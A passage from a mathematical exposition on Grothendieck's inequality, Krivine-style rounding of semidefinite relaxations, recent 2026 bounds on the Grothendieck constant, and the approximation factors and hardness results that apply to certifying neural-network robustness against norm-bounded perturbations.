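For t between 0 and 1, (2/π) arcsin t lies between 0.637t and t. It is close to 0.637t when t is small and equals t when t = 1. If no term Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ were negative, the expected total would therefore be at least 63.7% of SDP(A). But when A has negative entries, the best vectors may leave some terms negative, and rounding can leave these unchanged while shrinking the positive ones. For example, if the positive terms add up to 10 and come from small inner products, while the negative terms add up to −8 and come from inner products of size close to 1, the total is 2 before rounding but is expected to be about 6.4 − 8 = −1.6 afterwards.

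A weaker guarantee survives if the vectors are optimal for the relaxation. The k-th tensor power of a vector u lists all products of k coordinates of u, with repetition and in every order. Tensor powers of unit vectors are unit vectors, and the inner product of the k-th powers of u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ᵏ. Since SDP(A) is the maximum over all unit vectors, Σ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ᵏ lies between −SDP(A) and SDP(A) for every k. Now expand the arcsine:

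arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …

The coefficients are all positive and add up to arcsin 1 = π/2. The first term contributes SDP(A), and the others can subtract at most (π/2 − 1)·SDP(A). Multiplying by 2/π shows that the rounded signs have an expected objective value of at least (4/π − 1)·SDP(A), or about 27% of SDP(A), which is an approximation factor of 3.66.

### Krivine's preprocessing

Krivine eliminated the arcsine by replacing the vectors before rounding them. Suppose there are unit vectors uᵢ′ and vⱼ′ with

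⟨uᵢ′, vⱼ′⟩ = sin(c⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩)

for some constant c below π/2. Signs from a random hyperplane then have expected product (2/π) arcsin(sin(c⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩)) = (2c/π)⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩. Positive and negative terms now shrink by the same factor, and the expected total is exactly (2c/π)·SDP(A).

The new vectors come from the series sin(ct) = ct − c³t³/3! + c⁵t⁵/5! − …, where t is the inner product of uᵢ and vⱼ. The vector uᵢ′ has one block for each odd k, equal to √(cᵏ/k!) times the k-th tensor power of uᵢ. The vector vⱼ′ has the same form, with vⱼ in place of uᵢ and the signs of the blocks for k = 3, 7, 11 and so on reversed. The inner product of uᵢ′ and vⱼ′ is then sin(ct). Each new vector has squared length c + c³/3! + c⁵/5! + … = sinh c, which must equal 1, so c = ln(1 + √2), about 0.881.

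The minus signs apply only to the v's, so the construction requires two separate groups of unknowns, and the general quadratic problem on the cube needs a different method. The vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the algorithm never writes them out because it needs only the vectors' inner products. *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (Heilman, 2026) gives a more general form of the full procedure below.

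1. Solve the relaxation to obtain the vectors uᵢ and vⱼ.
2. Form a new N×N matrix of inner products. Its entry is sin(c⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩) for a pair from different groups, and sinh(c⟨uᵢ, uₖ⟩) or sinh(c⟨vⱼ, vₗ⟩) for a pair from the same group.
3. Factorise this matrix to obtain vectors uᵢ′ and vⱼ′ with N coordinates each.
4. Draw a Gaussian vector g and output the signs of ⟨g, uᵢ′⟩ and ⟨g, vⱼ′⟩.
5. Repeat step 4 and keep the best signs.

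The average value in step 4 is (2c/π)·SDP(A), or 0.561·SDP(A). Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average, so OPT(A) ≥ 0.561·SDP(A) for every matrix. This proves Grothendieck's inequality with the constant

π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.782,

which is also the algorithm's approximation factor.

The guarantee is for the average over draws, but the best of a few hundred draws is very likely to come close to it. No draw can exceed OPT(A), so for the average to be at least 0.561·OPT(A), at least 2.2% of draws must reach 0.551·OPT(A). The probability that 300 independent draws all fall short of this value is at most about 0.1%.

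### The two-by-two matrix

Let A again be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The maximum over signs is 2, but unit vectors can reach 2√2 by making each of the four terms equal to 1/√2. The largest singular value of A is √2, so setting all four dual variables to √2 is feasible and gives the upper bound ½·4√2 = 2√2. Thus SDP(A) = 2√2, or about 2.83.

With plain hyperplane rounding, each term has expected value (2/π) arcsin(1/√2) = ½, so the expected total is 2. Since 2 is the maximum, every draw gives an optimal solution.

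Krivine's preprocessing reduces the size of the inner products from 0.707 to 0.584, and the average total falls to 0.561 × 2.83, or about 1.59. For this matrix, every choice of signs gives either 2 or −2, because either one or three of the four terms are negative. An average of 1.59 therefore means about 90% of draws give 2 and the rest give −2. Two draws both give −2 about 1% of the time. A single draw is enough if the algorithm then resets each xᵢ to the sign of the i-th coordinate of Ay, because this step never lowers the value and always produces 2 for this matrix.

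Krivine's version has the better worst-case guarantee, 56% of SDP(A) against the 27% derived above for plain rounding, but it does worse on this matrix. Its average is the same fraction of SDP(A) for every matrix, even when the relaxation is exact. For the 1×1 matrix with entry 1, plain rounding always outputs two equal signs, which is correct, while Krivine's version outputs opposite signs 22% of the time. The worst-case guarantee is a poor predictor of performance on a given matrix, and an attacker can run both versions and keep the better result. Both start by solving the same relaxation, so the second rounding adds little work.

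### Upper bounds on Grothendieck's constant

Krivine conjectured that 1.782 was the exact value of K_G. To improve on it, one has to replace the random hyperplane. A Krivine rounding scheme projects each vector onto k random directions, which gives a random point in k-dimensional space, and then assigns signs to the points with two functions f and g, one for each group of vectors. Both functions are odd, so opposite points receive opposite signs. For unit vectors with inner product t, the expected product of the signs is (2/π)H(t), where

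H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + b₅t⁵ + …

depends on f and g. The preprocessing uses the inverse function of H instead of the sine. If a₁, a₃, … are the coefficients of that inverse, the new vectors have length 1 when |a₁|γ + |a₃|γ³ + … = 1, and the scheme proves that K_G ≤ π/(2γ). Krivine's original method is the case k = 1 with f and g both equal to the sign function, for which H is the arcsine.

Mark Braverman, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor disproved the conjecture in 2011. They showed that no scheme with k = 1 beats Krivine's bound, then used k = 2, where f and g divide a plane into two regions. Their method usually divides the plane along a straight line, but with a small probability it uses a curve defined by a polynomial of degree five. They proved that this improves on the bound if the probability is small enough, but did not say by how much. Heilman estimates from their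 argument that the improvement is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

Explicit improvements followed in two preprints of June 2026. Heilman lowered the bound by 10⁻⁵ with a single scheme in the plane, whose boundaries are cubic curves. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵*, analysed the same kind of scheme, with

f(x, y) = sign(y − ηh(x)) and g(x, y) = sign(y + ηh(x)),

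where h(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6 and η is about 0.045. This gives nearly the same gain, 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. They reached 6 × 10⁻⁵ by mixing hyperplane rounding with a scheme whose boundaries are polynomials of degree nine.

In August, Saha and colleagues let the number of dimensions grow without limit. If many independent pairs of Gaussian numbers each have correlation t, applying h to every number and adding the results separately for the first and second members of the pairs gives two sums with correlation t³. By the central limit theorem, these sums are nearly Gaussian after scaling. A scheme can therefore use coordinates whose correlation is t³, t⁵ or a combination of odd powers, which gives more freedom in shaping H. Their scheme lowers Krivine's bound by 3.47 × 10⁻⁴.

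Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, obtained a larger gain in October with the tensor-power argument that gave 27% for plain rounding. For any scheme, that argument guarantees at least the fraction

(2/π)(b₁ − |b₃| − |b₅| − …)

of SDP(A). Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had already proved that mixtures of Krivine schemes come arbitrarily close to K_G as the dimension grows. Heilman and colleagues gave a simpler proof, which shows that the largest value this fraction can approach, over all mixtures, is exactly 1/K_G. Their own mixture of 32 schemes reaches 0.56183.

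Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, proved a slightly smaller upper bound, 1.77987164, using a sign function of five variables that Ren had proposed in a public note. The note reports 1.779754 for the same construction. Peng computes an interval guaranteed to contain each coefficient up to degree 403, then bounds the sum of the remaining coefficients by 10⁻⁴.

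### Lower bounds and gap instances

The usual way to prove a lower bound on K_G is to construct a gap instance, a matrix for which SDP(A) is much larger than OPT(A). The two-by-two matrix is a gap instance that gives K_G ≥ √2.

Larger matrices give ratios approaching π/2, a lower bound that goes back to Grothendieck. Take many evenly spread points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with one row and one column for each, and let the entry for points p and q be ⟨p, q⟩. If every row and column uses its own point as its vector, the average term is the average of ⟨p, q⟩², which is 1/d. With signs x_p and y_q, the average term is the inner product of the average of x_p p and the average of y_q q. Each of these averages has length at most the average absolute value of one coordinate of a point on the sphere, which is about √(2/(πd)). Signs therefore achieve at most about 2/(πd), and the ratio approaches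 π/2 as d grows.

Alexander Davie in 1984 and James Reeds in 1991 (*A New Lower Bound on the Real Grothendieck Constant*) independently raised the bound to 1.6769 with a more elaborate high-dimensional construction. The next improvements came in March 2026. *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* (Heilman, 2026) added about 10⁻²⁶, and *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (Jones and Malavolta, 2026) added 10⁻¹².

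Saha and colleagues raised the lower bound to 6π/11 without constructing a matrix. They proved instead that every Krivine scheme satisfies

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

Plain hyperplane rounding, with b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6, meets this condition with equality. The inequality prevents a scheme from combining a large b₁ with a small cubic term. If b₁ is at most 11/12, then b₁ − |b₃| is at most 11/12 as well. If b₁ is larger, then b₃ is at least 2b₁ − 11/6, which is positive, so b₁ − |b₃| is at most 11/6 − b₁ and again below 11/12. No mixture of schemes can therefore guarantee more than (2/π)(11/12) = 11/(6π) of SDP(A). Since mixtures come arbitrarily close to 1/K_G, it follows that K_G ≥ 6π/11. (This derivation uses the October formula for 1/K_G; the August proof works with the coefficients of the inverse of H.)

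The proof of the inequality splits f and g into the part where they agree and the part where they differ. This reduces a question about every dimension to integrals in one variable, which a computer can bound rigorously. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI research system steered by the mathematicians discovered and first proved the lower bound, and that the mathematicians then verified the proof.

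The contrast with gap instances is smaller than it first appears. Heilman and colleagues point out that the same inequality bounds the best value that signs can achieve for an infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix, which finite matrices can approximate. They show more generally that limits on rounding schemes are dual to gap instances. Their search repeatedly finds the best signs for the current gap instance, adds them to a pool of rounding schemes, and chooses a new instance on which every scheme in the pool does badly.

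The search suggests that K_G is about 1.779. But proving a lower bound requires showing that no choice of signs does better on the chosen instance, and this was possible only for a simpler instance, which gives a lower bound of 1.773. The proof reduces the claim to a 44-dimensional optimisation problem and then to many numerical inequalities. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, assisted in both the search and the proof.

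| Date | Source | Lower bound on K_G | Upper bound on K_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Grothendieck | 1.5707 | 2.3013 |
| 1977 | Krivine | | 1.782214 |
| 1984, 1991 | Davie; Reeds | 1.67695 | |
| June 2026 | Heilman | | 1.782204 |
| June 2026 | Li and colleagues | | 1.782154 |
| August 2026 | Saha and colleagues | 1.71359 | 1.781867 |
| September 2026 | Peng | | 1.7813 |
| October 2026 | Heilman and colleagues | 1.773 | 1.779893 |
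| October 2026 | Peng | | 1.779872 |

### What the improvements change in practice

These gains have almost no effect on robustness calculations. A certificate uses SDP(A) or a dual point for the matrix at hand, and neither depends on K_G. For attacks, the guaranteed share of the optimum rises from 56.11% with Krivine's scheme to 56.18% with the best scheme of 2026. Because K_G is at least 1.773, no rounding of this relaxation can guarantee more than 56.41%, and under the Unique Games Conjecture no other polynomial-time method can either. If the relaxation fails to certify a radius for a bilinear score at the origin, an adversarial perturbation must exist within 1.3341 times that radius, down from 1.3350. On the two-by-two matrix, the new schemes raise the guaranteed average from 1.587 to 1.589, while resetting the xᵢ after a single draw raises it to 2.

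## Choosing a relaxation for other matrices and other norms

Krivine's factor of 1.782 holds when the unknowns are signs and fall into two separate groups. A quadratic score usually multiplies unknowns from a single group, and limiting something other than the largest coordinate changes the norm. Both differences affect the relaxation, the rounding and the factor.

### Positive semidefinite matrices

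The little Grothendieck problem is to maximise xᵀAx over vectors x with entries ±1, where A is positive semidefinite. The relaxation replaces each sign xᵢ with a unit vector uᵢ and maximises Σ aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩. As before, SDP is the relaxation's value and OPT is the true maximum.

Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that SDP is at most π/2 times OPT and that plain hyperplane rounding achieves this factor on average. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give a short proof. Write tᵢⱼ for ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩. The expected value of the rounded signs is

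(2/π) Σ aᵢⱼ arcsin tᵢⱼ = (2/π) (Σ aᵢⱼtᵢⱼ + (1/6) Σ aᵢⱼtᵢⱼ³ + (3/40) Σ aᵢⱼtᵢⱼ⁵ + …).

The first sum is SDP. The later sums can be negative for a general matrix, but they are nonnegative here because A is positive semidefinite. This means that aᵢⱼ = ⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩ for some vectors bᵢ. Also, tᵢⱼᵏ is the inner product of the k-th tensor powers of uᵢ and uⱼ. Let wᵢ be the vector whose entries are the products of each coordinate of bᵢ with each coordinate of the k-th tensor power of uᵢ. Then aᵢⱼtᵢⱼᵏ = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, and the sum over all i and j is ‖Σ wᵢ‖₂², which is nonnegative. The expected value is therefore at least (2/π)·SDP, or about 63.7% of SDP.

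As with Krivine's rounding, repeated draws come close to this average. Gasnikov and colleagues show that each draw reaches (2/π − δ)·SDP with probability at least δ/(1 − 2/π + δ), which is about 2.7% for δ = 0.01.

No analysis of this relaxation can improve on π/2. The matrix of inner products between evenly spread points on a sphere, which gives the lower bound K_G ≥ π/2, is positive semidefinite, and its ratio approaches π/2 as the dimension grows. In the plane, the ratio approaches only π²/8, or about 1.234.

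The square of the ∞→2 norm of a matrix N is the maximum for NᵀN, so the factor for the norm is √(π/2), or about 1.253. For a two-layer network under Euclidean perturbations, Wang and colleagues therefore obtain a bound at most 25.3% above the formal Lipschitz constant. This bound certifies at least 79.8% of the radius that the exact formal constant would certify. On the earlier three-unit network, the relaxation is exact, because its objective, 18‖u₁ − u₂‖₂² + 2‖u₃ + u₄‖₂², cannot exceed 80, and a choice of signs attains 80.

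A triangle, three points with a link between every pair, is the smallest graph that shows a gap. Its Laplacian is the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and

xᵀAx = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₁ − x₃)².

Each term is 4 if the two signs differ and 0 otherwise. At most two of the three pairs can differ, so the true maximum is 8. For unit vectors the sum equals 9 − ‖u₁ + u₂ + u₃‖₂². Three vectors at 120° to one another sum to zero, so the relaxation has value 9 and the ratio is 9/8. Because they sum to zero, no hyperplane has all three on one side, so every draw splits them two against one and gives the optimum, although Nesterov's theorem guarantees an average of only 5.73. For Laplacians of graphs with non-negative weights, Michel Goemans and David Williamson had already proved a better factor, about 1.14, in their work on MAX CUT.

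The diagonal of a matrix affects these factors. When the variables are signs, the diagonal only adds a constant to the objective, which is 6 for the triangle. Without that constant, the true maximum is 2, the relaxation has value 3, and the ratio rises from 1.125 to 1.5. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity makes any symmetric matrix positive semidefinite, but Nesterov's guarantee then covers the added constant too. If the constant is large, the guarantee may give no useful bound on the part that depends on the signs.

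### The general quadratic problem on the cube

This relaxation cannot guarantee a constant factor for a symmetric matrix with zero diagonal and no further structure. If n is even and aᵢⱼ = −1 for all i ≠ j, the objective is n − (x₁ + … + xₙ)², which has maximum n and minimum −n(n − 1). In the Grothendieck problem, by contrast, the minimum is always the negative of the maximum.

The rounding methods for two groups rely on that symmetry to keep each later sum in the arcsine series between −SDP and SDP. With one group, those sums can be as low as −(n − 1)·SDP in this example. Krivine's preprocessing can't be used either, because it treats the two groups differently. Replacing the second copy of x with a new group y and computing an ∞→1 norm gives a valid upper bound, but in this example the bound is n(n − 1) and the true value is n.

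A rounding method for one group has to preserve all the inner products up to a common factor. Gaussian projections do this exactly, since the average of ⟨g, uᵢ⟩⟨g, uⱼ⟩ is ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, but they can be arbitrarily large. In 2004, Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth solved this by scaling and truncating the projections. Their method, with the last step made deterministic, is as follows.

1. Solve the relaxation to obtain unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ.
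2. Draw a Gaussian vector g and compute hᵢ = ⟨g, uᵢ⟩/T, where T = 2√(ln n).
3. Replace every hᵢ above 1 by 1 and every hᵢ below −1 by −1.
4. Go through the coordinates in turn, moving each to +1 or −1, whichever gives the larger value.

Step 4 loses nothing because the diagonal is zero. Without step 3, the average value would be SDP/T², or SDP/(4 ln n). Each hᵢ needs truncating with probability at most 1/n², so truncation changes the total by an amount of order Σ|aᵢⱼ|/n². The pairs of unknowns can be divided into at most n matchings, which are sets of pairs with no unknown in common, and some matching carries at least a 1/n share of Σ|aᵢⱼ|. If we choose signs that make every term in that matching positive, then randomly flip both signs in each pair together, the other terms average zero, so OPT ≥ Σ|aᵢⱼ|/n. Truncation therefore changes the total by at most an amount of order OPT/n, and for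 large n the factor is about 4 ln n.

Arkadi Nemirovski, Cornelis Roos and Tamás Terlaky had proved a logarithmic factor in 1999, using random signs in place of Gaussian numbers. Let V be the matrix whose rows are the vectors uᵢ. Rotating all the vectors together changes no inner product, so we may rotate them until VᵀAV is diagonal. The diagonal entries add up to SDP. For any list ξ of signs, the point z = Vξ therefore satisfies

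zᵀAz = ξᵀ(VᵀAV)ξ = SDP,

exactly and for every draw. Each coordinate of z is a weighted sum of random signs, with squared weights adding up to 1, so it exceeds t in size with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). With t² = 2 ln(4n), all n coordinates stay between −t and t at least half the time. Dividing z by t then gives a point of the cube with value SDP/(2 ln 4n), which step 4 turns into signs. (An attack that keeps the full value and accepts a larger radius omits the division.) For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is 16.1.

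Better rounding cannot remove the logarithm, because the worst ratio of SDP to OPT is of order ln n, as Gasnikov and colleagues note. Many matrices have a smaller ratio, though, because most of their entries are zero. A matrix's graph has one point for each unknown and a link between points i and j wherever aᵢⱼ is not zero. The Grothendieck constant of the graph is the largest ratio of SDP to OPT over all matrices with that pattern of links. Khot and Naor apply it to spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets, and to clustering.

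Noga Alon, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor introduced this constant in 2006. They proved that it is at most of order log χ, where χ is the number of colours needed to colour the points so that linked points differ. It is at least of order log ω, where ω is the size of the largest set of points all linked to one another. If every pair is linked, χ and ω both equal the number of points, n, and the constant is of order log n. If the points fall into two groups, with links only between the groups, two colours are enough and the constant is at most K_G.

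Suppose an image classifier's quadratic score contains no squares and multiplies each pixel only by its eight neighbours. Four colours are enough for a grid of any size, and the extra unknown that absorbs a linear term needs a fifth because it is linked to every pixel. The factor is therefore bounded by a constant at every input, however many pixels the image has.

### Perturbations measured in other norms

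The ℓp norm of z is (Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For perturbations with ‖z‖ₚ ≤ δ, the gradient bound for a two-layer network is half the ∞→p* norm of the extended matrix [M, M**1**], where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. A bilinear score at the origin leads to the p→p* norm when each group of coordinates is separately limited in ℓp norm.

A constant-factor approximation is known for the p→q norm whenever p ≥ 2 ≥ q. The norm of A is the maximum of Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ subject to ‖y‖ₚ ≤ 1 and ‖x‖q* ≤ 1. The relaxation replaces yⱼ by a vector vⱼ, and the constraint on y becomes Σ‖vⱼ‖₂ᵖ ≤ 1. In terms of the matrix X of inner products, this is Σ Xⱼⱼ^(p/2) ≤ 1, which is convex when p ≥ 2 but not when p < 2. The constraint on x is likewise convex when q* ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 2, and together these give the condition p ≥ 2 ≥ q.

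The rounding in *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding* (2018) starts with preprocessing in the style of Krivine. It then projects the direction of each vⱼ onto a random Gaussian vector to obtain a number hⱼ, sets

yⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖₂ · sign(hⱼ) · |hⱼ|^(p*−1),

and rescales y to have p-norm 1. For p = ∞ the exponent is 0 and this is ordinary hyperplane rounding. For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so yⱼ is proportional to the projection itself.

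Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, gives the factor as

(1 + ε₀) / (ln(1 + √2) · γₚ* · γ_q), with ε₀ ≤ 0.00863,

where γᵣ is (E|g|ʳ)^(1/r) for a standard Gaussian number g. For p = ∞ and q = 1 this is Krivine's 1.782, apart from ε₀. For perturbations bounded in ℓ4 norm, the gradient bound is an ∞→4/3 norm and the factor is 1.65. The formula is not always the best choice. It gives 1.43 for the ∞→2 norm, where Nesterov's method gives 1.253, and 1.14 for the 2→2 norm, which is the largest singular value and can be computed to any precision.

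When p lies strictly between 1 and 2, the gradient bound is an ∞→q norm with q above 2. Wang and colleagues point out that this norm is hard to approximate even within almost polynomial factors, which grow faster than any power of log n. When p = 1, no relaxation is needed, because the ∞→∞ norm of a matrix is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. For the three-unit network, this norm gives a constant of 4, which certifies every ℓ1 radius below 1/4 at the input (0.3, 0.1). The certificate is tight, because lowering x₂ by 1/4 brings the score to zero.

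The difficulty of maximising a quadratic score under ℓ1 perturbations depends on its matrix. Bhattiprolu (2026), in *Inapproximability of ℓ1→ℓ2 Subspace Distortion*, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum of a general quadratic form over the ℓ1 ball within an almost polynomial factor. This result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve all the problems in NP in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial. Two special cases are much easier. If the form contains no squares, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum within a factor of 1 + ε for every fixed ε > 0. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, the maximum equals the largest diagonal entry and is reached at a corner of the ball, where only one coordinate changes.

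A wide range of norms are easy to approximate when the matrix has no negative entries. *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor 1 − ε of the p→q norm whenever p ≥ q ≥ 1. Its running time is roughly the number of nonzero entries divided by pε. The best y has no negative coordinates, so we can write yⱼ = sⱼ^(1/p), where the sⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1. The objective is concave in s, so every local maximum is global. For p = ∞, the best y is a vector of ones, so no search is needed.

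The method also covers matrices that become non-negative after reversing the signs of some rows and columns. A quick check for this starts by fixing the sign of one row. Each nonzero entry in that row then determines the sign of its column, each of those columns determines the signs of further rows, and so on until all the signs are fixed or two requirements conflict. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) fails this check. A trained network usually has positive and negative weights that don't fit this pattern, so this case is probably rare in robustness problems.

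### Arbitrary symmetric convex sets

Some perturbation sets are not ℓp balls. For example, a set can bound both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, or limit the differences between neighbouring pixels. Let K be a bounded convex set that contains a ball around the origin and contains −z whenever it contains z. Its gauge ρ(z) is the smallest t ≥ 0 for which z lies in tK. When K is the cube, ρ(z) = ‖z‖∞. The task is to maximise zᵀAz over K for any symmetric matrix A.

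Vijay Bhattiprolu, Euiwoong Lee and Assaf Naor proposed a general method in 2021. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (Neykov, 2025) restates their main results. The method replaces the point z with a random Gaussian vector of mean zero and covariance matrix W. It requires the average of ρ(z)² to be at most 1 and maximises Σ aᵢⱼWᵢⱼ, which is the average of zᵀAz. U(K) denotes the set of covariance matrices that meet this requirement.

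This reformulation has the same maximum as the original problem. Suppose that some W in U(K) has value s > 0. Then zᵀAz − sρ(z)² is at least zero on average, so some nonzero z has zᵀAz ≥ sρ(z)², and z/ρ(z) is a point of K with value at least s. Conversely, every point z of K gives an allowed covariance matrix zzᵀ with the same value. The reformulated problem is still difficult because U(K) is usually not convex.

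The type-2 constant of K limits how far from convex it can be. It is the smallest T such that, for every finite list of vectors z₁, …, zₘ and independent random signs εₖ,

E ρ(ε₁z₁ + … + εₘzₘ)² ≤ T² (ρ(z₁)² + … + ρ(zₘ)²).

For the Euclidean norm, the two sides are equal with T = 1 because the cross terms average to zero. Now take a weighted average ΣλₖWₖ of matrices in U(K). A Gaussian vector with this covariance is Σ√λₖ·zₖ, where the zₖ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariances Wₖ. Randomly flipping the signs of the terms doesn't change the distribution of the sum, so its average squared gauge is at most T²Σλₖ = T². Every such average therefore lies in T²·U(K), so replacing U(K) with its convex hull enlarges it by at most a factor of T².

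According to Neykov, T is 1 for every ellipsoid and at most of order √p for ℓp balls with 2 ≤ p < ∞. For the cube it is at most of order √(log n), which agrees with the logarithmic factor for the general quadratic problem. For p below 2, taking the zₖ to be the coordinate directions shows that T is at least n^(1/p − 1/2). With 784 pixels and p = 1, this bound is 28, so T² is at least 784.

For example, when K is an ℓp ball with 2 ≤ p < ∞, we can replace U(K) with the larger convex set of covariance matrices W satisfying Σ Wᵢᵢ^(p/2) ≤ 1. For such a W, the average of ‖z‖ₚᵖ is at most γₚᵖ, so the average of ‖z‖ₚ² is at most γₚ². The factor is therefore γₚ² = (E|g|ᵖ)^(2/p). It is 1 for p = 2, where the problem is to find the largest eigenvalue, and √3 ≈ 1.73 for p = 4. For large p, it grows in proportion to p.

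For a general K, the algorithm needs a small type-2 constant and an approximate separation procedure for U(K). It also needs known radii r and R such that K contains the Euclidean ball of radius r and lies inside the one of radius R. Given a matrix W, the separation procedure either confirms that W lies in α·U(K) or finds a hyperplane that separates W from U(K). With high probability, the algorithm then returns a point of K whose value is within a factor of about α of the maximum.

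Such procedures exist for several families of sets:

- If the gauge does not change when coordinates are permuted or change sign, the factor is at most of order T⁶ log⁴(eT).
- If sign changes leave K unchanged and the squares of its points, taken coordinate by coordinate, form a convex set, the factor is at most of order log n. The intersection of a cube and a Euclidean ball has this property.
- If two sets both have algorithms with factor α, their intersection has one with factor of order α times the larger of their two values of T².

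Linear changes of coordinates preserve these guarantees.

If both T and α stay bounded as n grows, the factor is constant. Bhattiprolu, Lee and Naor also proved a conditional hardness result. Bhattiprolu explains that if the hardness result for ℓ1 extends to every p below 2, then approximation within an almost polynomial factor is hard for every family of sets whose type-2 constant grows like a power of n. Whether it extends is still open.

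### A short guide

For perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball, the choice of relaxation depends first on whether the unknowns fall into two groups. If they do not, it depends on whether the matrix is positive semidefinite, and then on how many colours its graph needs. For other ℓp norms, it depends first on whether p is at least 2.

| Problem | Where it arises | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 norm | Bilinear score at the origin, or gradient bound, under ℓ∞ perturbations | Unit vectors, Krivine rounding | 1.782 |
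| Positive semidefinite form over signs | Convex quadratic score without linear terms | Unit vectors, random hyperplane | π/2 ≈ 1.571 |
| ∞→2 norm | Gradient bound under ℓ2 perturbations | The same, applied to NᵀN | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 |
| Any zero-diagonal form over signs | Quadratic score under ℓ∞ perturbations | Unit vectors, scaled random signs | 2 ln(4n) |
| The same, with a graph that needs χ colours | Score with local interactions | Unit vectors | Order log χ |
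| ∞→q norm, 1 < q < 2 | Gradient bound under ℓp perturbations, 2 < p < ∞ | Vectors of bounded length, generalised Krivine rounding | 1.43 to 1.80 |
| ∞→q norm, 2 < q < ∞ | Gradient bound under ℓp perturbations, 1 < p < 2 | None with a constant factor | Almost polynomial factors ruled out |
| ∞→∞ norm | Gradient bound under ℓ1 perturbations | Largest row sum of absolute values | 1 |
| Any quadratic form over an ℓp ball, 2 ≤ p < ∞ | Quadratic score without linear terms | Gaussian covariance | (E\|g\|ᵖ)^(2/p) |
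| p→q norm of a non-negative matrix, p ≥ q | Bilinear score with no negative coefficients | Concave reformulation | 1/(1 − ε) |
| Any quadratic form over another symmetric convex set | Combined or smoothness limits on the perturbation | Gaussian covariance with approximate separation | About α |

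## Which approximation factors are ruled out

For some of these problems, a better algorithm would contradict a standard conjecture. The proofs start from a yes-or-no question that researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can answer. They turn each instance of the question into a matrix whose maximum is at least c if the answer is yes and at most s if it is no. A polynomial-time algorithm with a factor below c/s would therefore answer the question.

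Every such result is therefore conditional on at least P ≠ NP. The Unique Games Conjecture is often stated as the claim that its problem about systems of equations is NP-hard. In that form it rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, so the bounds below that rest on the conjecture also require P ≠ NP.

### From MAX CUT to signs

Any graph can be represented by a matrix A with one row for each link. The row has +1 at one end of the link, −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. If y assigns a sign to each point, the link's entry in Ay is ±2 when its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise. So ‖Ay‖₁ is twice the number of links cut by splitting the points according to sign, and the ∞→1 norm of A is twice the maximum cut. (Alon and Naor use each row twice, with opposite signs, which gives four times the maximum cut.) For a triangle, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1).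 The best split cuts two links, so the norm is 4.

An exact algorithm for the Grothendieck problem would thus solve MAX CUT, and an approximation algorithm would approximate MAX CUT within the same factor. Khot and O'Donnell (2009), in *SDP gaps and UGC-hardness for Max-Cut-Gain*, cite the best NP-hardness result for MAX CUT, by Johan Håstad and by Luca Trevisan and colleagues. Even if some split of a graph cuts 17/21 of the edges, finding a split that cuts noticeably more than 16/21 is NP-hard. This rules out factors below 17/16, or 1.0625, unless P = NP.

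The same bound holds for the little Grothendieck problem, because AᵀA is the graph's Laplacian. The little problem is a special case of the Grothendieck problem, even though it has only one group of signs. If P = NᵀN is positive semidefinite, then xᵀPy is the inner product of Nx and Ny, which is at most the larger of ‖Nx‖₂² and ‖Ny‖₂². Requiring the two groups to be equal therefore doesn't change the maximum, so any lower bound for the little problem also applies to the Grothendieck problem.

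### A reduction that reaches π/2

Nesterov's factor for the little Grothendieck problem is π/2. *Tight Hardness of the Non-Commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2017) proved that achieving any smaller factor is NP-hard. Khot and Naor had previously proved this assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

The proof is meant to rule out approximation factors below √(π/2) for the largest ℓ1 norm that a linear map can produce from a vector of Euclidean length 1. This quantity is the ∞→2 norm of the transposed matrix, so its square is the maximum in a little Grothendieck problem.

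1. **Start from Label Cover.** In this problem, each point of a graph needs one of n labels. Each link has two maps, one for each of its ends, which sort the n labels into k classes. A labelling satisfies the link if the labels at its two ends fall into the same class. For every ζ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some labelling satisfies every link from graphs where every labelling satisfies less than a fraction ζ of them.

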